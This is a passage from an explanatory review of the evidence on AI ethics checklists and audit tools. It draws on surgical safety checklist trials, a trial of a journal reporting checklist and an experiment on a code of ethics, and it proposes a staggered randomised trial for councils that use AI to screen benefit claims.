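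Auditors had more trouble getting and using evidence than finding questions to ask. One auditor at a civil society group complained that companies mostly gave access to people willing to praise their technology. Others collected data from public websites, but their software kept breaking and they worried about being sued. A government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and how to get useful figures from them. The researchers found no tool designed to help auditors manage or process such data.

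Auditors also had little support after the audit, with only 15 tools to help them publicise their results or press for change. One auditor argued that designing the penalties should be as important as designing the audit. The exact counts are out of date because the search ended in September 2023, and it covered mainly English-language tools. But a new list of questions would be little help to an auditor who already has 41 lists to choose from and can't get the data to answer the questions on them.

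### The box-ticking objection

The most common complaint about ethics checklists is that people can complete one without thinking about ethics. In the 2020 study, one participant recalled that engineers had ticked off every item on security checklists and wrongly assumed that their software was secure. Madaio and colleagues add that most AI ethics checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, which can make a hard choice look like a simple matter of compliance. For example, a council might be able to catch more fraud by accepting more false alarms about disabled claimants. People disagree about whether that would be fair, and ticking a box marked "fairness" would hide the disagreement.

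In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society about model cards and similar documents. One concern was that companies would publish documents about their most admirable models and leave out the riskiest. Voluntary checklists could have the same problem, because a company could answer every question honestly and still mislead the public by choosing which system to assess.

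Defenders of checklists reply that incentives and authority decide whether people use a list honestly. Aviation research offers some support for this. After several crashes in the 1980s involving misused checklists, researchers found that pilots skipped items or ran several together when they thought other checks covered them. Airlines often used the aircraft manufacturer's lists and seldom adapted them to their own procedures. The researchers concluded that the lists were only the "outer shell" of the problem, and that the airline's procedures and culture mattered more.

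A participant in the 2020 study said that teams at their company used to release software despite accessibility problems, such as features that disabled people couldn't use. Later the teams began to block those releases, and a single person could raise a problem by pointing to the checklist. In the 2024 study, the health manager said that the fairness checklist was useful for people who acted in "good faith", but did not know how to get a whole company to do so.

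This reply is partly convincing. It explains why the same form can be busywork in one company and a reason to delay a launch in another. But accepting it means accepting that a checklist can't do much by itself. The list gives managers something definite to enforce, since they can't easily order staff to "be fair" but can refuse to approve a launch until someone has answered question 12.

Accessibility may also be an unusually easy case. Whether a blind person's screen reader can read a button has a clear answer, but how to balance errors between two groups often doesn't.

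Stronger incentives can make box-ticking worse. If a vice-president reviews managers' fairness ratings every quarter, the managers have a good reason to report high ratings. Another participant in the 2020 study said that product managers' rewards already encouraged them to look as if they had done the right thing. The people who enforce a checklist should therefore include someone who checks the answers and gains nothing from a good score.

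### How rarely anyone tests the tools

Two reviews show that most of these tools have had little testing. Berman, Madaio and colleagues found mostly small studies of how easily people can use a tool. They chose 37 publications on 27 tools for variety, from a list of 145 tools, so their counts are not estimates for the whole field. Nine of the publications reported workshops, seven only worked through an example, and three described the developers' own experience with their tool. Some evaluators recruited participants only at their own company, and others relied on computer science students.

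Short tests of a checklist can miss obstacles that users describe in interviews. An engineer may fill it in easily during an hour-long test, then fail to persuade a manager to allow time for it in a real project. Companies may have done better evaluations privately, but outsiders can't use those to choose a checklist.

Kuehnert and colleagues looked for any sign that makers had checked their tools, and found it for 82 of 226 (36.3%). Of those 82, about 19 dealt with putting a system into use, 22 with monitoring it and eight with the role of the communities it affects. Some tools did more than one. The reviewers relied on each tool's own documentation, so they could have missed later tests by other people.

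But their standard for validation was low. They counted the Microsoft fairness checklist as validated, although its designers had asked practitioners about it but had not yet tried it with teams. It was one of just two validated tools that covered every stage of a system's life.

### What interviews can establish

Interviews are a good way to find out how a checklist might work or fail. An engineer can explain in an interview that she raised no concerns because she wanted to protect her career, whereas a log can record only that she raised none. Interviewers can also ask follow-up questions, which lets them discover obstacles that a survey's designers would not have thought to include.

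In several of these studies, the people who answer the questions often lack the power to act on the answers. Madaio worked on both fairness checklist studies, so they are not fully independent. But different researchers heard much the same from users of the canvas, which makes the finding more credible.

As in the study of AstraZeneca's audit, the obstacles reported by users of the canvas are more convincing than their praise. Most interviewees had championed the canvas in their organisations, and seven of the 22 worked for its publisher. Two of the three researchers also worked there part-time.

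Interviews can't establish how much a checklist changes, partly because people who volunteer for them tend to be more enthusiastic than other users. The Open Data Institute recorded 3,525 downloads of the canvas in 2024, and someone who only glanced at it once was unlikely to end up in the study. Berman and colleagues warn that a sample of keen participants can lead evaluators to overestimate a tool's effect.

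Participants' **wish to please** the researchers can also affect their answers. In both fairness checklist studies, participants gave their opinions to researchers who had helped design the checklist. Other answers were second-hand. For example, users of the canvas said it had changed their colleagues' minds, but the colleagues might have disagreed, or agreed in the meeting and carried on as before.

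The most serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose a manager who already doubted a project used the canvas to write down her doubts, then cancelled the project. She could truthfully say that the canvas had helped to stop it, even if she would have cancelled it anyway. To estimate the canvas's effect, researchers would need to compare projects whose managers used it with similar projects whose managers didn't, ideally in an experiment.

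Even without a comparison group, researchers could rely less on memory. Berman and colleagues recommend writing down each step by which a tool is supposed to produce its result, and ideally testing every step. For the canvas, a researcher could copy the list of actions agreed at a workshop, then check the project's records six months later to see which ones the team had carried out.

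## Controlled studies of whether checklists change behaviour or results

Controlled studies compare people who use a tool with similar people who don't. They are hard to find for AI ethics checklists because the people who develop these tools rarely test whether they work. The most useful controlled evidence comes from general software development, surgery and scientific publishing. None of it measures harm from an AI system in operation.

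### Showing developers a code of ethics

The closest experiment in computing tested a code of ethics, which sets out principles but doesn't ask anyone to answer questions about a system. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and read 11 scenarios about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

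The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. In a scenario resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

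The control group also got a reminder about ethics, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding the code to that reminder. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it would probably have missed a difference of 15 percentage points on any one scenario. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the answers show what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would do with a deadline approaching. The result is reasonable evidence that showing developers a code has no large effect, but weak evidence about checklists, which, unlike a code, require an answer to each question.

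A side result may be more useful to people who write checklists. None of the nineteen students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the students who recognised it may have differed in other ways, but it would be easy to test a checklist that puts a real case beside each question.

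### The surgical checklist

Advocates of AI checklists often point to medicine, as *E-LENS* does with its biomedical ethics questionnaires. But the best-known results come from a very different list, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The surgical team confirms some of its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks the patient's identity and allergies, for example, and counts the sponges to make sure none is left inside the patient.

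Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards, and found that deaths fell by almost half.

A much larger test came from Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. It found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

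Neither study had a control group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties began without the checklist and adopted it one after another, in random order. For three to four months of the ten-month trial, some specialties were using the checklist while others had not yet started.

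| Study | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |
| Norway | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% → 12.4% |

Changes within each row are more informative than differences between rows, because researchers counted complications differently in each study. In the eight hospitals, trained staff followed patients and recorded major complications. The Norwegian figures include minor complications, and the Ontario figures come from administrative records, which can miss some complications.

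The Norwegian result is often quoted as a fall to 11.5%, which excludes 820 operations where staff used only part of the checklist or none of it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, criticises this exclusion because those operations may have been unusual. Including them raises the rate to 12.4%, still a large improvement. The Norwegian death rates in the table also exclude them. The change in patient mix is a harder problem. Orthopaedic patients, who have far fewer complications than heart and chest patients, made up 33% of the operations before the checklist and 55% of those with it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a clear effect, but with only five specialties, chance differences between them could matter a lot.

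The same review describes a trial in India that randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without a checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell, but the total rate of complications did not.

### Why Ontario got a different result

Surgery tends to get safer over time, and people may work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect), so a study without a control group can overstate a checklist's benefit. But the eight-hospital study and the Ontario study both compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group, so this weakness can't by itself explain why their results differ. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because the Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out the drop of almost half seen in the eight hospitals.

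Adherence is a more promising explanation. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but staff probably marked some checklists complete without carrying out every step. In the Norwegian trial, where nurses recorded its use during surgery, staff completed all three parts in 73% of operations. Urbach and colleagues also mention a Dutch hospital that fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after making it compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, but that comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams may skip it when a patient is already in serious trouble.

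Training also differed. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, management support, and a visit from the main researchers, who also told the hospital where its care was weak. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals used some special programme to introduce the checklist, so the training probably differed more in quality than in whether it took place.

Two hospitals in the 2009 study show how hard it is to separate the checklist's effect from other causes. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist has an item on antibiotics, so this is the kind of improvement it was designed to produce. At the other, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That share didn't change, yet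 the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also requires the team to introduce themselves and discuss the operation, so better teamwork may have caused the improvement, but the cause may also have been unrelated to the checklist.

The researchers still disagree. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande objected that the Ontario study included many outpatients, who rarely die from surgery, and looked at only the first few months. But outpatients don't fully explain the result, because the fall in deaths among Ontario's inpatients, from 1.71% to 1.58%, was not significant either.

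Haynes and Gawande also cited Scotland, which introduced the checklist with much more support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) reports that surgical deaths there fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who didn't have surgery. The non-surgical group makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although the checklist was part of a wider safety programme.

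David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that the successes come from selected hospitals. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of checklists, coaching and team training, but not in the state as a whole. Hospitals that finish such a programme might have improved without it. Haynes and Gawande accepted much of this, but replied that even motivated teams need a tool.

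A surgical checklist probably reduces complications when hospitals train their staff and the staff use it, but its effect on deaths is less certain. Ontario's experience is the better guide for a government that wants to require every deployer of AI to complete a form, because a popular checklist became a routine requirement there.

### A compulsory form that nobody checked

Surgeons have to say the checklist items aloud in front of colleagues. Most AI ethics checklists are closer to the form in Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (IICARus). The trial tested a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which cover what scientists should report about animal experiments, such as how many animals they used and why.

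The researchers randomly split 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed the authors to say they had to complete the checklist and give the page where the manuscript dealt with each item. Authors who ignored two requests could proceed anyway, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The journal eventually accepted 672 of the papers. Two trained reviewers then assessed each accepted paper without knowing which group it was in.

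No paper in either group met all 38 requirements. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant requirements without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Only the requirement to describe the animals' living conditions, such as their food and the temperature, showed a significant improvement, from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%. Only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group lacked a completed form, so missing forms explain little of the checklist's weak effect.

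The checklist may have slightly affected other items. The checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 requirements, worse on six and the same on three, but most of the differences were tiny. Hair and colleagues had designed the trial to detect improvements large enough to justify the extra work. The checklist added a median of three days to papers' time in the editorial office.

The one clear success was an item that authors could easily fix, because they knew what the animals ate and could add a sentence about it. Authors who had not planned the number of animals in advance could not do so afterwards. An ethics checklist for a running AI system has the same limitation. It may prompt a council to add a missing phone number to its letters, but it can't supply records of past errors if nobody kept them.

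Other evidence suggests that authors don't always fill in such forms accurately. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018, of which only three came with a completed guideline checklist, and found inconsistencies between the checklists and the papers. Firmer rules may help. Hair and colleagues mention that reporting improved more at ten Nature journals than at comparable journals after the Nature journals required authors to complete a checklist when revising their papers.

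AI researchers already complete a similar form. The instructions for the NeurIPS conference, reproduced in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), require a checklist covering ethics and social impact, among other topics. The organisers reject a paper that omits the checklist, but generally don't reject one for a "No" answer. This gives authors a reason to submit the form and less reason to lie on it. The conference also asks reviewers to consider the answers when they judge the paper, but it would take a separate trial to find out whether this makes the answers more accurate.

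### Which AI items resemble surgical ones

The surgical checklist has several advantages that most AI ethics checklists lack. Many of its items are definite actions that take seconds, such as checking that someone has marked the correct knee. Strong evidence supports some of these items. Haynes and colleagues cite studies in which giving antibiotics at the right time cut infections by 33% to 88%. The result of an operation is usually clear within 30 days, and a team that does several operations a day gets plenty of practice with the checklist.

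Some items for a running AI system have similar qualities. Here are four that a council could use for its benefits-screening system.

| In the operating room | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation | Confirm that the software version and its use are the ones the council approved |
| Count the sponges and needles | Compare the number of claims that entered the system with the number that came out |
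| Check that the oxygen monitor works | Check that the log is recording decisions and overrides |
| Prepare for heavy blood loss | Test that staff can switch the system off and process claims by hand |

Staff could complete all four items every week, and a colleague could check the answers. The evidence from surgery is most relevant to items like these. But no one has shown that they reduce harm to claimants, and they would not reveal whether the system is fair.

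Items on fairness are harder to compare with surgery. Calculating the error rate for disabled claimants is a definite action, but if the rate is too high, staff may not know how to lower it, and it may take months to find out whether a repair worked. Other items have no surgical equivalent. ALTAI covers effects on democracy, for example, and a council can't confirm in ten seconds that its software has none. A checklist can remind someone of a forgotten step, but a reminder can't settle a disagreement about the answer.

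How surgeons use the list may also matter more than its items. They answer together and aloud, while they can still stop. A council could copy this by having the data team, a caseworker and a manager go through a short list before each software update, with any of them able to delay it.

### A trial for systems in operation

Researchers could test an AI checklist with a larger version of the Norwegian design. Suppose 40 councils use AI to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. The researchers would assign whole councils to the checklist, because a caseworker who has learned to question the system's score would still know to do so when handling a claim from the control group. All 40 councils would start without the checklist. After three months, ten chosen at random would adopt it, and another ten would follow every three months until all of them had it.

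Until the last ten councils started using the checklist, the researchers could compare councils with and without it in the same month. A recession or a new benefits law would affect both groups. Every council would know it was in a study, so extra care under observation would be less likely to distort the comparison.

The main outcome should be harm to claimants, such as the share who wrongly lose a payment. Experienced caseworkers from elsewhere could reassess a random sample of claims without knowing whether the council had started using the checklist. Councils in both groups would correct any mistakes the caseworkers found, but those mistakes would still count in the results. The number of complaints would be a poor substitute, since a good checklist might lead a council to tell more people how to complain.

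To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrongful losses from 4% to 3%, researchers running such a trial would have to review about 5,300 claims decided without the checklist and 5,300 decided with it, or roughly 265 per council. The real number would be higher, because claims handled by the same council tend to have similar results. Detecting a change among disabled claimants alone would require a separate, similarly large sample of their claims.

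Shared software is the most awkward problem. If one council's checklist leads the provider to correct a fault, councils still waiting for the checklist may get the same correction, and the trial will underestimate the checklist's benefit. If there are enough providers, researchers could assign all of each provider's customers to start together. Otherwise, they could limit the trial to things each council controls, such as staff training and letters to claimants, and record every software update.

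The main analysis should include every council from its assigned starting date, even if its staff ignore the checklist. Someone outside the council should observe how staff use it, given Ontario's experience with self-reported figures. The researchers could also randomly assign half of the councils an outside reviewer who checks the answers against the records and can require repairs. If only those councils improved, the money would be better spent on reviewers than on a longer checklist.

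A government that plans to make checklists compulsory is unusually well placed to run such a trial. It could phase in the requirement over a year and draw lots to decide which organisations go first, and the main expense would be reviewing cases. New York's Local Law 144 instead applied to all covered employers from the same date, which left no similar employers in the city for comparison.
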